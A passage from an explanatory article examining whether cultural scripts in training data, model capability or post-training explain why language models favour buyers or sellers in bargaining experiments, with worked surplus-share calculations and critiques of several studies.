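# Do cultural scripts in training data explain why language models favour buyers or sellers?

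## How a bargain between language models is set up and scored

Large language models learn to predict text and can then follow instructions in ordinary language. Developers use them to build agents, which carry out tasks over many steps for a person or a firm, such as haggling over a price. When one model plays the buyer and another the seller, one role often gets more than half of the gain from the deal. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that English text is full of shoppers looking for a bargain, so models bargaining in English favour the buyer. Other possible explanations are the models' capability, later stages of their training, or the instructions and rules of the experiment.

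The answer matters because people and firms have begun to use such agents for real purchases, and a bias towards one role that would be trivial in a single sale adds up over thousands of contracts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also cite Project Deal, a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded the employees' belongings without human intervention in the negotiations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, expect consumers and merchants to delegate ordinary shopping in the same way.

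### Two models and two private limits

Several of the experiments run on NegotiationArena, an open-source platform for games between models. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built it for *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) applies it to later models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In its buying-and-selling game, the software opens a separate conversation for each player, beginning with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). One prompt assigns the role of a seller who wants a high price for a single object, X, which cost 40 ZUP (an invented currency) to produce. The other assigns the role of a buyer who wants a low price, has 100 ZUP and will pay at most 60. Neither prompt contains the other player's cost or limit.

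The seller goes first. At each turn, a model fills in tagged fields, including its reasoning, a message to the other player, an answer to the last offer and a new offer. The software removes the private fields, such as the reasoning, and passes the rest to the other model as if a human user had typed it. The game ends when a model writes ACCEPT in the answer field, or after ten turns without a deal. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) includes a game of this type in which the seller asks for 80, the buyer offers 40, and the buyer accepts 50 some rounds later.

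Other researchers change almost all of these details. Zhu and colleagues use real products, let the buyer open, and have another model read the conversation to decide whether the buyer has agreed. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, the sale goes through at the midpoint between the two prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) separates binding offers from chat, because in free conversation it can be hard to tell an offer from a price that someone only mentions.

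The seller always moves first in NegotiationArena, so any effect of moving first is counted in the seller's results. An early price can act as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it. In games between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first price and the last.

To study language, experimenters keep the game fixed and vary the instructions. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, add a sentence telling each model to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, and run the game without that sentence as the English baseline. Each such version is a language condition. (All their figures in this section come from the revised version of the paper.)

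### From a price to a buyer share

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept, or the highest a buyer will pay. It usually depends on the person's other options. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a shopper can buy a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and a vendor can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so those are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off.

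The surplus is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, here one dollar. It is the gain that a deal creates, and the price only divides it. If *b* is the buyer's reservation price, *s* the seller's and *p* the agreed price, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The buyer share is the buyer's part of the surplus:

buyer share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

In their English baseline, Sinha and colleagues report an average "buyer advantage" of 12.88 and an average "seller advantage" of 7.12. These are the two sides' gains, which add up to a surplus of 20. Rounded to 13 and 7, they correspond to a price of 47 when the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60. The buyer's share of the surplus is 13/20, or 65%.

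Role asymmetry is a systematic departure from an even split that follows the role, buyer or seller. An average price of 47 over many games and several models might be evidence of it, but a single sale at 47 is not. The even split is a natural benchmark when the rules treat both sides alike, and John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem also prescribes it for a game like this one. It fits less well when the rules favour one side. Liang and Xu tell their models how much each side loses by waiting, and when the buyer loses far more than the seller, the buyer should in theory get only about 13% of the surplus.

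### The same price on other scales

Few papers report a buyer share directly. The table converts the price of 47 into five measures that papers use, and does the same for a price of 50, which is an even split. The targets and the list price are invented for the example.

| Measure | Calculation at 47 | Value at 47 | Value at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer share | (60 − 47) / 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Seller's gain minus buyer's, over the surplus (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | (7 − 13) / 20 | −0.30 | 0 |
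| Win or loss (Bianchi and colleagues; Jeon and colleagues) | 47 is below 50 | buyer wins | tie |
| Position between a buyer's target of 40 and a seller's target of 70 | (47 − 40) / 30 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Discount from a list price of 80 (Zhu and colleagues) | (80 − 47) / 80 | 41% | 37.5% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also use the phrase "seller's advantage", but for the difference between the two gains. The same deal therefore has a seller advantage of −6 in their paper, or −0.30 after dividing by the surplus, and 7 in the other.

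The scale between targets needs the most care, because a target is a price to aim for, and a negotiator can miss it and still be glad of the deal. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) introduced a widely used collection of bargains between people over Craigslist adverts. Both sides see the listing price, and the buyer also receives a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of it. One television, listed at $275, sold for $225 to a buyer whose target was $192. With the listing price as the seller's target, the sale lies 40% of the way up from the buyer's target to the seller's, which looks like a good result for the buyer. If the buyer had been given the 50% target, the same sale would lie 64% of the way up and look like a good result for the seller.

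Researchers have to assume each side's price limit to calculate the buyer's share of the surplus from such data. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) follows the convention of setting the seller's reservation price at 70% of the listing price and the buyer's at the listing price. Under that assumption, the television buyer took 61% of the surplus.

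Win rates don't measure how much a player wins or loses by. A buyer who pays 49 and a buyer who pays 41 have both won, so a player who wins most games narrowly and loses the rest heavily can have a high win rate but a poor average result. In Jeon and colleagues' results, GPT-4-Turbo won 139 games as a buyer and lost 141, yet the average price was 52, which is a buyer share of only 40%. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In Sinha and colleagues' study, the seller's win rate fell from 41% in English to 32% in Gujarati, while the seller's average gain rose from 7.12 to 7.93, although the change in the gain was not statistically significant.

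Averages can also misrepresent individual games. Across all 1,737 games of Jeon and colleagues, in which most players also had a personality to act out, the figures imply an average price of about 49.3 and a buyer share of about 54%, but few games may have ended near those values. Prices averaged 41 when the buyer won and nearly 60 when the seller did, so the typical game was close to a one-sided win for the buyer or the seller.

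When a seller sells below cost, the buyer's share of the surplus exceeds 100%. This happened in certain pairings reported by Sinha and colleagues, where the buyer gained 26.5 to 28.1 on average although the surplus was only 20. Liang and Xu remove loss-making deals before they analyse how the surplus divides, arguing that the share has no clear meaning for such deals. Two studies of the same models could therefore report different splits only because one removes these deals and the other keeps them.

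### When there is no deal, there is no price

A failed negotiation produces no price, so an average price or buyer share describes only the games that ended in agreement. That average can shift because a different set of games reached agreement.

Suppose that 100 games all end in a deal, 80 at a price of 47 and 20 at 55. The average price is 48.6 and the buyer share is 57%. Under another condition, the 20 games that settled at 55 end without a deal and nothing else changes. The average price then falls to 47 and the buyer share rises to 65%, even though 80 buyers pay the same price as before and the other 20 get nothing.

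In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both the share of the surplus that buyer models took on completed deals and a score that counts a failed deal as zero and penalises offers over budget. On completed deals, gpt-oss-120b without its reasoning mode took 40% of the surplus and Kimi-K2-Thinking took 37%. But gpt-oss-120b reached a deal in only 78% of its negotiations, against 91% for Kimi, and Kimi had the higher score, at 0.34 against 0.29. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern among sellers, where GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but closed too few of them to earn much in total.

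Researchers score failed deals differently. Miceli-Barone and colleagues enter them as zero for both sides, so the two average shares add up to the agreement rate rather than 100%. Liang and Xu count them as zero when measuring how much value the models create, but leave them out when measuring who gets it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, draws on older research on human negotiation to argue that a failed deal differs from a bad price and needs its own analysis. The safest practice is to report the agreement rate beside the split.

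Readers can use the deal rate to work out how much selection could distort the results. In the English condition of Sinha and colleagues, 340 of 350 games ended in a deal. If the other ten had closed at the worst price for the buyer within the limits, the buyer's average gain would have been 12.5 instead of 12.9. Selection therefore cannot explain much in that condition, though it could explain a great deal in an experiment where a fifth of the games end without a deal.

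### Playing against a copy, playing against a rival

In self-play, the same model takes both roles, so neither side is more capable. A buyer share that stays well away from 50% must therefore come from the role or from something tied to it, such as the opening move or better information. Self-play cannot distinguish a strong buyer from a weak seller, because either would produce the same share.

Cross-play, a negotiation between two different models, can help show whether a lopsided split comes from a strong buyer or a weak seller. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, the flagship model of the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the buyer 91% of the surplus in self-play. When it sold to models from other companies, it kept 27%, which suggests that it is a weak seller.

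Cross-play mixes the effect of the role with the skill of the model filling it, so the remedy is to have each pair of models bargain twice, swapping roles. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to Google's Gemini-3-Pro, Liang and Xu measured a buyer share of 54.3%; when Gemini sold to GPT, it was 43.0%. If role and skill simply add up, the average of the two, 48.7%, reflects the role, and half the gap between them, just under 6 points, reflects Gemini's greater skill as a negotiator. Someone who looked only at the first result would have reported an advantage for buyers that the average does not show.

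Sinha and colleagues used only cross-play, in which each model bargains against a different model. They ran every pairing of four models in both directions, swapping the buyer and seller roles, and planned 30 games for each in each language. Averaging the results balances out differences in skill, but it does not show how each model would bargain against itself.

### Where a bargaining habit could come from

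Training shapes a model's behaviour in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and so picks up grammar, facts and how many human encounters usually go. Training-data composition is how much of each language, genre and point of view that text contains. If the text had a thousand pages of advice for car buyers for every page of advice for car dealers, the model would be trained on far more advice about bargaining as a buyer, though this might not affect how it bargains.

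A cultural script is an expectation that people in a culture learn and share about how an encounter, such as a purchase, unfolds and who does what. Such scripts can explain why language models favour buyers or sellers only if the scripts appear in the training data, differ between languages, and remain in the finished model.

Cultural scripts learned from training data may not survive post-training, the later training on demonstrations, ratings or rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can change bargaining drastically. Liu and colleagues trained a mid-sized Qwen model as a buyer, rewarding it according to the share of the surplus it captured. Its share on completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, though the reward did not involve culture or language. Companies post-train commercial models for other aims, mainly to make them helpful and safe, and rarely publish the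 details. Liang and Xu found that models from different companies split the surplus differently. They listed training-data composition, reward criteria, safety tuning and the guidelines for human raters as possible causes, but their experiment could not distinguish between them.

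## The argument that English text teaches models to favour buyers

Sinha and colleagues made the fullest case for the cultural explanation in the first version of their paper, from January 2026. In the revised version, they used more games and added significance tests, and found no significant effect of language on how buyers and sellers split the surplus. The original argument, which has five steps, is still worth setting out carefully because it gives one cause for two observations: buyers did better than sellers in English, and buyers did less well in some other languages.

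1. People in different cultures bargain differently.
2. The text they write records how they bargain.
3. English text over-represents Western consumers negotiating for a good deal, while commercial text in Indian languages records the trade of the bazaar.
4. A model that learns to predict this text also learns the pattern of bargaining in it.
5. The language of a conversation calls up the pattern that goes with that language.

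Suppose most English passages in which a customer asks for a discount end with the seller agreeing. A model that has learned to continue such passages will tend to concede when it plays the seller and ask for more when it plays the buyer. Both roles would follow the same pattern, so the buyer would have an advantage even if one model played both.

### Whose script is it?

The idea of a script comes from early research on getting computers to understand stories. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced it to account for what people know about everyday situations, and described a program called SAM that used scripts to understand text. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) defined a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". If John goes into a restaurant, dislikes his hamburger and complains to the waitress, readers aren't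 puzzled that nobody has mentioned a waitress before, because their restaurant script already includes one.

Schank wrote each script from the point of view of one player. His restaurant script follows the customer, who comes in hungry, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The cook would need a different script. The cultural argument depends on scripts having a point of view. If English text about buying and selling mostly follows the customer, a model could learn what a successful purchase looks like without learning much about a successful sale. By the same logic, text about the bazaar would help sellers only if it followed the merchant. A bazaar is also full of customers who haggle hard, and text written from their side should help buyers.

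In Schank's account, people learn scripts by repetition, so someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one. Certain words or circumstances, which he called headers, activate a script. The word "restaurant" or hunger can activate the restaurant script, but a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not.

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people share such routines. They asked Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do in one of five situations. The 37 students who described grocery shopping mentioned 814 actions, and only 26 of these were actions that no other student mentioned. When the researchers split the group in half, the frequencies of each action in the two halves correlated at 0.85. The agreement is strong, but the researchers themselves called the group homogeneous, and they did not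 compare cultures.

The grocery script only partly fits the argument. The shopper enters, gets a cart, compares prices, waits in line and pays the cashier. The script follows the buyer, as the argument requires, but nobody haggles. An American consumer looking for a good deal may compare price tags, which gives little practice in talking a seller down from 60 to 47. Advice on buying cars or houses would be a better source for a bargaining script.

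Schank classed bargaining as a plan rather than a script. People put plans together from general knowledge of goals when they have no routine to follow. Someone who wants an object that another person controls can ask for it, bargain with a favour or another object, threaten the owner or steal it. If models bargain by planning, the goals in their prompts and their skill at reasoning should matter more than any remembered routine. Defenders of the cultural argument could answer that Schank let any sequence become a script if it happened often enough, and that people who shop in bazaars haggle every day. But then the contrast would be between Indian text that contains a haggling script and English text that mostly lacks one.

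The claim that models can learn scripts from text is less doubtful. *ScEdit* (2025), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in models, describes script generation as a longstanding challenge that has become more feasible with language models. The last step of the argument is weaker, because Schank's headers were words and circumstances within a language, while here the header is the language itself. Sinha and colleagues cite some evidence on each side in their revised version. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4's moral judgments vary with the language of the prompt, which suggests that language can call up different norms. Tam and colleagues found that reasoning models often work through a problem in English even when the input is in another language, so an English script might remain active throughout.

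### Values, manners and stereotypes

In the January version, Sinha and colleagues proposed three mechanisms by which language could affect a bargain.

The first is encoded values. Text reflects the values of the society that produced it, and a model may reproduce them. To describe those values, Sinha and colleagues used the national scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared countries by surveying employees. In his classic tables, the United States scores 91 for individualism and India scores 48. For power distance, or how far people accept unequal power, the United States scores 40 and India scores 77.

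These scores alone do not favour either role. An individualistic seller wants a high price as much as an individualistic buyer wants a low one, and both players in these games bargain under the same language condition. Hofstede also gave India a single score on each scale, so his figures cannot explain why two Indian languages would produce different prices.

The second mechanism is linguistic pragmatics, which concerns how people use language to do things beyond the literal meaning of their words, such as refusing politely or showing respect. Hindi has three words for "you", which differ in familiarity and respect. A language in which blunt refusal sounds rude might lead to softer counteroffers and longer conversations. Again, it is hard to see why this would help sellers in particular, unless buyers have to be more deferential than sellers.

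The third mechanism is stereotype activation, in which naming a language leads the model to draw on what its training text associates with that language's speakers. This mechanism can favour one role over the other. If a community has a reputation for shrewd selling, a model told to bargain in that community's language may bargain more shrewdly as a seller.

### The January results

In the January experiment, four models played NegotiationArena's buying-and-selling game, a game about dividing a sum of money and a game about exchanging resources, in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marwadi. Each pairing played ten times per language.

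Sinha and colleagues reported 3,600 games in total, but the design seems to yield only 1,800. Four models make 12 pairings when the order of the roles counts, and each pairing played three games ten times in each of five languages. The higher figure apparently counts the order of the roles twice. If the total was 1,800, each language had 120 buying-and-selling games.

The table gives the buyer's average gain in the January version, with the buyer share and the average price that follow from it.

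| Language condition | Buyer's average gain, out of 20 | Buyer share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.1 | 65.5% | 46.9 |
| Hindi | 12.5 | 62.5% | 47.5 |
| Gujarati | 11.6 | 58% | 48.4 |
| Punjabi | 8.9 | 44.5% | 51.1 |
| Marwadi | 7.7 | 38.5% | 52.3 |

Buyers did best in English, consistent with the argument, and their share of the surplus was 27 percentage points higher than in Marwadi. But sellers took the larger share in only two of the four Indian languages. Buyers still took well over half in Hindi and Gujarati, and their unweighted average share across the four Indian languages was 51%.

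The Hindi result is the hardest to reconcile with this argument. Hindi has far more written text than the other three Indian languages, so models have had the best chance to learn a bazaar script in it, yet the result is almost the same as in English. Much Hindi text online may be about modern retail, or models may handle Hindi partly through English, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

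The English games also lacked the persona prompt, a sentence added in the Indian conditions to assign the language, so some of the gap between English and the Indian languages could come from that instruction. Comparisons among the Indian languages avoid this problem, and the most interesting is between Hindi and Marwadi.

### A language close to Hindi with a very different result

People speak Marwadi, also spelled Marwari, mainly in the Indian state of Rajasthan. It is so close to Hindi that the Indian census counts its speakers under Hindi. Yet the buyer share was 62.5% in the Hindi condition and 38.5% in the Marwadi condition. If grammar and manners of speech drove the prices, the two shares should have been similar.

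Sinha and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype. The Marwaris are a merchant community known across India for trade and moneylending, and text about them probably often mentions business. On this reading, the models responded more to the community's reputation than to any property of the language. The comparison gives this reading some support, because it holds the linguistic features roughly constant while the reputation changes.

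If the word "Marwadi" in a prompt is enough to make a model bargain like a trader, the language of the conversation may have little effect. A model told in English to act as a Marwadi merchant might bargain in the same way. This effect would still come from training text, but from text about Marwaris in any language, including English, not from commercial text written in Marwadi.

Both players received the Marwadi persona. Traders buy as well as sell, so a shrewd trader in the buyer's role should push the price down. The stereotype can raise the price only if the models associate it mainly with selling, or if it toughens sellers more than buyers.

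Gujaratis also have a long-standing reputation in India as merchants, so a trader stereotype should have helped sellers in Gujarati as well. But the buyer share in Gujarati was 58%, nearer to Hindi than to Marwadi. Punjabi speakers are less associated with trade, yet the Punjabi result was nearer to Marwadi. Sinha and colleagues proposed the stereotype explanation only for Marwadi, and it fits that result better than it fits the results for all four languages. Poor command of Marwadi, for which there is little training text, could also have affected the bargaining.

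### Haggling over an apartment as if shopping online

Some independent evidence suggests that models bargain like consumers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from the Craigslist collection. They read 50 of the dialogues closely and remarked that the models seemed to negotiate as if they were shopping online, based on the length and tone of the messages. In their main example, a seller with a target of $2,550 for an apartment and a buyer with a target of $1,530 settled at $2,150 after a short, friendly exchange.

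People don't usually buy an apartment the way they buy a phone case, so the remark does suggest that the models fall back on a familiar routine. But it is only an impression, and the prompts may have set the tone instead, since the items and their descriptions came from an online marketplace.

The prices from the same study do not support a routine that favours buyers. The study was mainly designed to measure anchoring. Takenami and colleagues compared a baseline with games in which they told the seller to open above its target, and with games in which they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Both sides were copies of the same model, with randomly assigned personalities. They scored the results using price limits that they set by formula and did not give to the models. The table converts their scores into buyer shares under those limits. A negative share means the average price was above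 the buyer's assumed limit.

| Model playing both roles | Baseline | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7% | −72% | −61% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | −60% | −37% |
| Llama 3 | 74% | −37% | −4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4% | −68% | −33% |

In the baseline, sellers did better than buyers with three of the four models. The assumed limits affect the exact shares, but they are symmetric between the two targets, so they have little effect on the comparison between roles. If an online-shopping script influenced these dialogues, it did not generally give buyers the larger share of the surplus.

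The instruction to open high cut the buyer's share by roughly 65 to 110 points, several times the largest difference between languages in the January results, though the two figures are only loosely comparable because the goods and the scoring differ. In 32 of the 50 dialogues in which GPT-4o played both sides, the buyer paid more after the high opening and reported greater satisfaction, perhaps because it had talked the seller down from a higher figure. A model can thus act like a consumer who has won a discount while paying a higher price, which weakens the inference that a model that behaves like a shopper will get a better deal.

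Practitioners also worry about Western bias in models. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 experienced negotiators who work in conflict zones. One concern the negotiators raised was that Western bias in a model might influence the conclusions they draw from its analysis. This supports the general idea that models reflect a cultural point of view, but the interviews did not cover prices or buyers and sellers.

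### The seller opened, and the buyer won

In the January version, Sinha and colleagues set out six predictions before their results. The first was that English would give an advantage to the proposer, the player who makes the opening offer. In the buying-and-selling game, that player is the seller. If the prediction applies to this game, the English result contradicts it, because the buyer got 65.5% of the surplus.

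The prediction may fit only the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Proposers did come out ahead in the revised version, averaging 62 units out of 100 in English to the other player's 36. But a prediction limited to that game does not support a buyer's advantage in a sale. An assertive English-speaking proposer is a different character from a successful English-speaking shopper, who in this game would be the player accepting or refusing the offer.

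Evidence on anchoring suggests that opening a sale does not handicap the seller, even if it reveals something about the seller's hopes. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models bargained over a camera, and the average price was higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. It was lower still when the buyer opened. In theory, the ten-turn limit in NegotiationArena should also help the seller, because the buyer has the tenth turn and can then only accept or refuse the seller's last offer.

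If making the first offer helps, the sellers in the January experiment had an advantage and still did badly in English. A defender of the cultural argument could fairly take this as a sign that something strong outweighed it. But the result does not identify the cause, and others had already explained the pattern differently. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50 in the same game, and that GPT-4 as a buyer paid only 41 on average. They suggested an explanation that does not depend on a cultural script, which is that buyers have more flexibility in their tactics and more powerful models can exploit it.

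### Differences without tests, and text that nobody could inspect

The January version gave no significance tests for the differences between languages, but the revised version allows a rough check. In the revised version, the buyer's gain had a standard deviation of about 10 to 12 points within each language. If individual games varied as much in January, an average over 120 games has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gaps between English and Hindi (0.6 points) and between English and Gujarati (1.5) could then easily be due to chance. The gaps between English and Punjabi (4.2) and between English and Marwadi (5.4) are about three and four standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

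This calculation treats the 120 games as independent, but they came from only four models. Ten games between the same two models give less information about models in general than ten games between ten different pairs. The Punjabi gap is also unstable, since the buyer's average gain in Punjabi rose from 8.9 in the January version to 11.8 in the revised version.

Even a large and stable difference between languages would not show that English training text favours buyers or that Marwadi text favours sellers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged in January that they had no access to the models' training data. They could observe the prompts, conversations and prices, but they could not count how often the text in each language takes the buyer's or the seller's side. The cultural scripts are therefore inferred from the same prices that they are supposed to explain.

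## The explanation from model capability and post-training

Developers choose a model's size, how to train it and what kind of assistant it becomes. A rival explanation is that these choices affect the split of the surplus more than the culture in the training text does. The main evidence is that different models divide the surplus very differently even when they bargain in the same language under the same instructions.

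### Architecture, capability and post-training

Architecture is the design of the neural network, including its layers and how information passes between them. Capability is what the model can do, such as keeping track of offers or working out whether a price would result in a loss. Post-training can raise capability, for example when developers reward a model for solving mathematical problems. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in architecture, capability, post-training and training text.

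Researchers sometimes say "architecture" when they mean "model". In their revised version, Sinha and colleagues write that effects of language persist "across different model architectures", but they compared four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic that may differ in much besides architecture. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training two differently designed networks on the same text, post-training them in the same way and comparing how they bargain. None of the studies discussed here did this. The evidence therefore bears on capability and post-training, and often cannot separate the effects of those two either.

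Neither model capability nor post-training automatically favours one role. A more capable model should do better against a weaker one whether it buys or sells. This can explain an uneven split in cross-play, but in self-play capability matters only if one role is harder than the other. If post-training teaches a model to give way, both copies in self-play would have that habit, so it would help buyers only if models gave way more readily when selling.

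### Nine models under the same instructions

Liang and Xu compared nine models over 9,840 negotiations, with a flagship, a mid-range model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain for up to ten rounds over the number of units and the total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. The prompts also give each side a patience figure, which sets how fast its profit shrinks. At 0.9, a deal is worth 10% less to that side with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it is worth 60% less.

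In the main experiment, each model bargained against itself 240 times, and the buyer opened half of the games. The table gives the buyer share.

| Company | Flagship | Mid-range | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% (GPT-5.2) | 42% (GPT-5-mini) | 40% (GPT-4o-mini) | 40% |
| Google | 54% (Gemini-3-Pro) | 51% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 44% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 50% |
| Alibaba | 91% (Qwen3-Max) | 67% (Qwen3-32B) | 53% (Qwen2.5-14B) | 70% |

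All nine models read English prompts, so a shopper's script in English text should have helped buyers throughout. But all three OpenAI models favoured the seller, and the model that most favoured buyers was Qwen3-Max, from a Chinese company. The overall average of 53.5% slightly favours buyers only because it includes Qwen3-Max; the other eight models average 49%. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer made $1,405 per deal and the seller $131. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the buyer made $607 and the seller $926.

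Capability alone doesn't explain this pattern. The flagship model's buyer share is higher than the baseline model's by 39 points at Alibaba and 10 at Google, but lower by 2 at OpenAI. The company doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since the buyer shares of Alibaba's own models differ by more than the 30-point gap between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's.

Capability had a much clearer effect on mistakes. One side accepted a loss in 19% of the baseline models' deals and in none of the flagships' deals. Qwen3-Max sellers gave away nearly all of the surplus in self-play but never sold at a loss, so a very lopsided split can occur even when the model can do the arithmetic.

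### A strong buyer and a weak seller

Liang and Xu also had the three flagships bargain with one another in both roles. The next table shows the buyer share for every pairing, including self-play.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max took a larger share from each of the three sellers than the other two buyers did. As a seller, it kept the smallest share against every buyer. Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest model in these mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But that average includes games against Qwen3-Max as a seller, which Qwen3-Max as a buyer faced only in self-play. General negotiating skill would help a model in both roles, so it does not explain why Qwen3-Max was the strongest buyer and the weakest seller.

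As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took more than four rounds on average to settle with other companies' sellers, but as a seller it took just over two. Liang and Xu read the models' reasoning and found that Gemini often opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2's reasoning discussed fair splits. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond with a price of its production cost plus a margin.

Cost-plus pricing gives the buyer most of the surplus when the buyer values the goods at far more than they cost to make. It is a common business practice that a model could have learned from text. Qwen's soft selling could therefore come from pre-training as easily as from post-training, though not from the English shopper's script.

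Between two models from the same company, the effect of capability was closer to what one would expect, and the stronger model did better in both roles. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer took 35% of the surplus, and when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the buyer took 52%. But the buyer's average share was 44%, so the pair still favoured the seller after the difference in skill had cancelled out.

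### Testing whether the split is a fixed habit

If a model favoured one side because of how it worded its messages, the bias should disappear when it cannot write any. Liang and Xu reran the main experiment with numerical offers only. With Qwen3-Max, the buyers' share was again 91%, so neither politeness nor persuasion explains why it favoured buyers. The average across all models moved by only about a point, but some models changed more. The buyers' share rose from 40% to 64% with GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, while two of Google's models shifted a few points towards sellers.

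Liang and Xu report that the order of the three companies stayed the same after this change, but their figures for individual models support this only for Alibaba. Without messages, the simple averages are 52% for OpenAI, 46% for Google and 67% for Alibaba, so OpenAI and Google swap places. The original order did hold in another version of the game, in which the prompts didn't mention patience.

Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort had little effect on the split between buyer and seller. The buyer's share was 41% at low effort, 38% at medium and 37% at high, and the differences were not statistically significant. Higher effort did lead to quicker agreements. Liang and Xu ran this test on only one model, so reasoning could still affect the split in a model that favours one side more strongly.

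Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family made fewer loss-making deals, but their deals were more lopsided. The buyer share was 63% for the model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), 67% for the one with 32 billion and 91% for Qwen3-Max, whose size Alibaba has not disclosed. Most of the increase came between the 32-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-Max, which may differ in post-training as well as size. If buyers did well only because weak models sell badly, their advantage should have shrunk as the models improved, instead of growing.

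In another test, Liang and Xu doubled the price at which the buyer could resell the product, from $60 to $120, which tripled the margin over the seller's cost. They reasoned that a trained-in tendency should produce the same percentage split whatever the stakes, while a strategic player would bargain harder when more money was available. They ran this test only on OpenAI's models:

| Model | Buyer share at $60 | Buyer share at $120 |
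|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 67% |

GPT-5.2's change was small and not statistically significant, as a fixed tendency would predict. But in the standard theory of alternating offers, which Liang and Xu use as a benchmark, the percentage split also depends on patience and not on the size of the surplus. A stable share is therefore consistent with either good strategy or a trained habit. The instability of the other two models is more informative, because a model whose buyer share rises by 27 points when the resale price changes has no fixed preference for sellers. One possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini bases its prices partly on cost, so most of any extra margin goes to the buyer.

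### How much patience explains

Liang and Xu report that the patience stated in the prompts accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share of the surplus, which seems to leave little room for differences between models. The buyer took 71% of the surplus when the prompts made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and 40% with the most impatient buyers and patient sellers.

The 90% is a share of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain, which was only 15% of the total variation between negotiations. They used four factors: patience, capability tier, the strength of demand and who moved first. Patience contributed about 14 of the 15 percentage points and capability about 1.

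The four factors did not include the company that made the model. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviation suggests that the company accounts for about 13% of the variation in the split and the individual model for about 20%, compared with about 10% for how patient the prompts made the two sides. Liang and Xu's own analysis gives a somewhat higher figure for patience.

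### One weak seller in the English average

Sinha and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between the effects of model and language. All four models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. In the English games of the revised version, GPT-4o gained between 19.1 and 20.0 of the 20 units of surplus as a seller.

The paper reports that GPT-3.5 gained 0.2 to 0.9 as a seller, but this is probably a mistake. Buyers gained 26.5 to 28.1 in games involving GPT-3.5, so the sellers in those games must have lost 6.5 to 8.1. The paper attributes the buyers' gains to GPT-3.5 itself, which cannot be right for every pairing, because GPT-4o as a seller left its buyers almost nothing. GPT-3.5 was probably the seller in these games, as the Gujarati results suggest. In Gujarati, its reported gain as a seller is −2.0 to −0.4 and the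 reported buyers' gain is 20.4 to 22.0, and these figures match exactly if GPT-3.5 was the seller in both.

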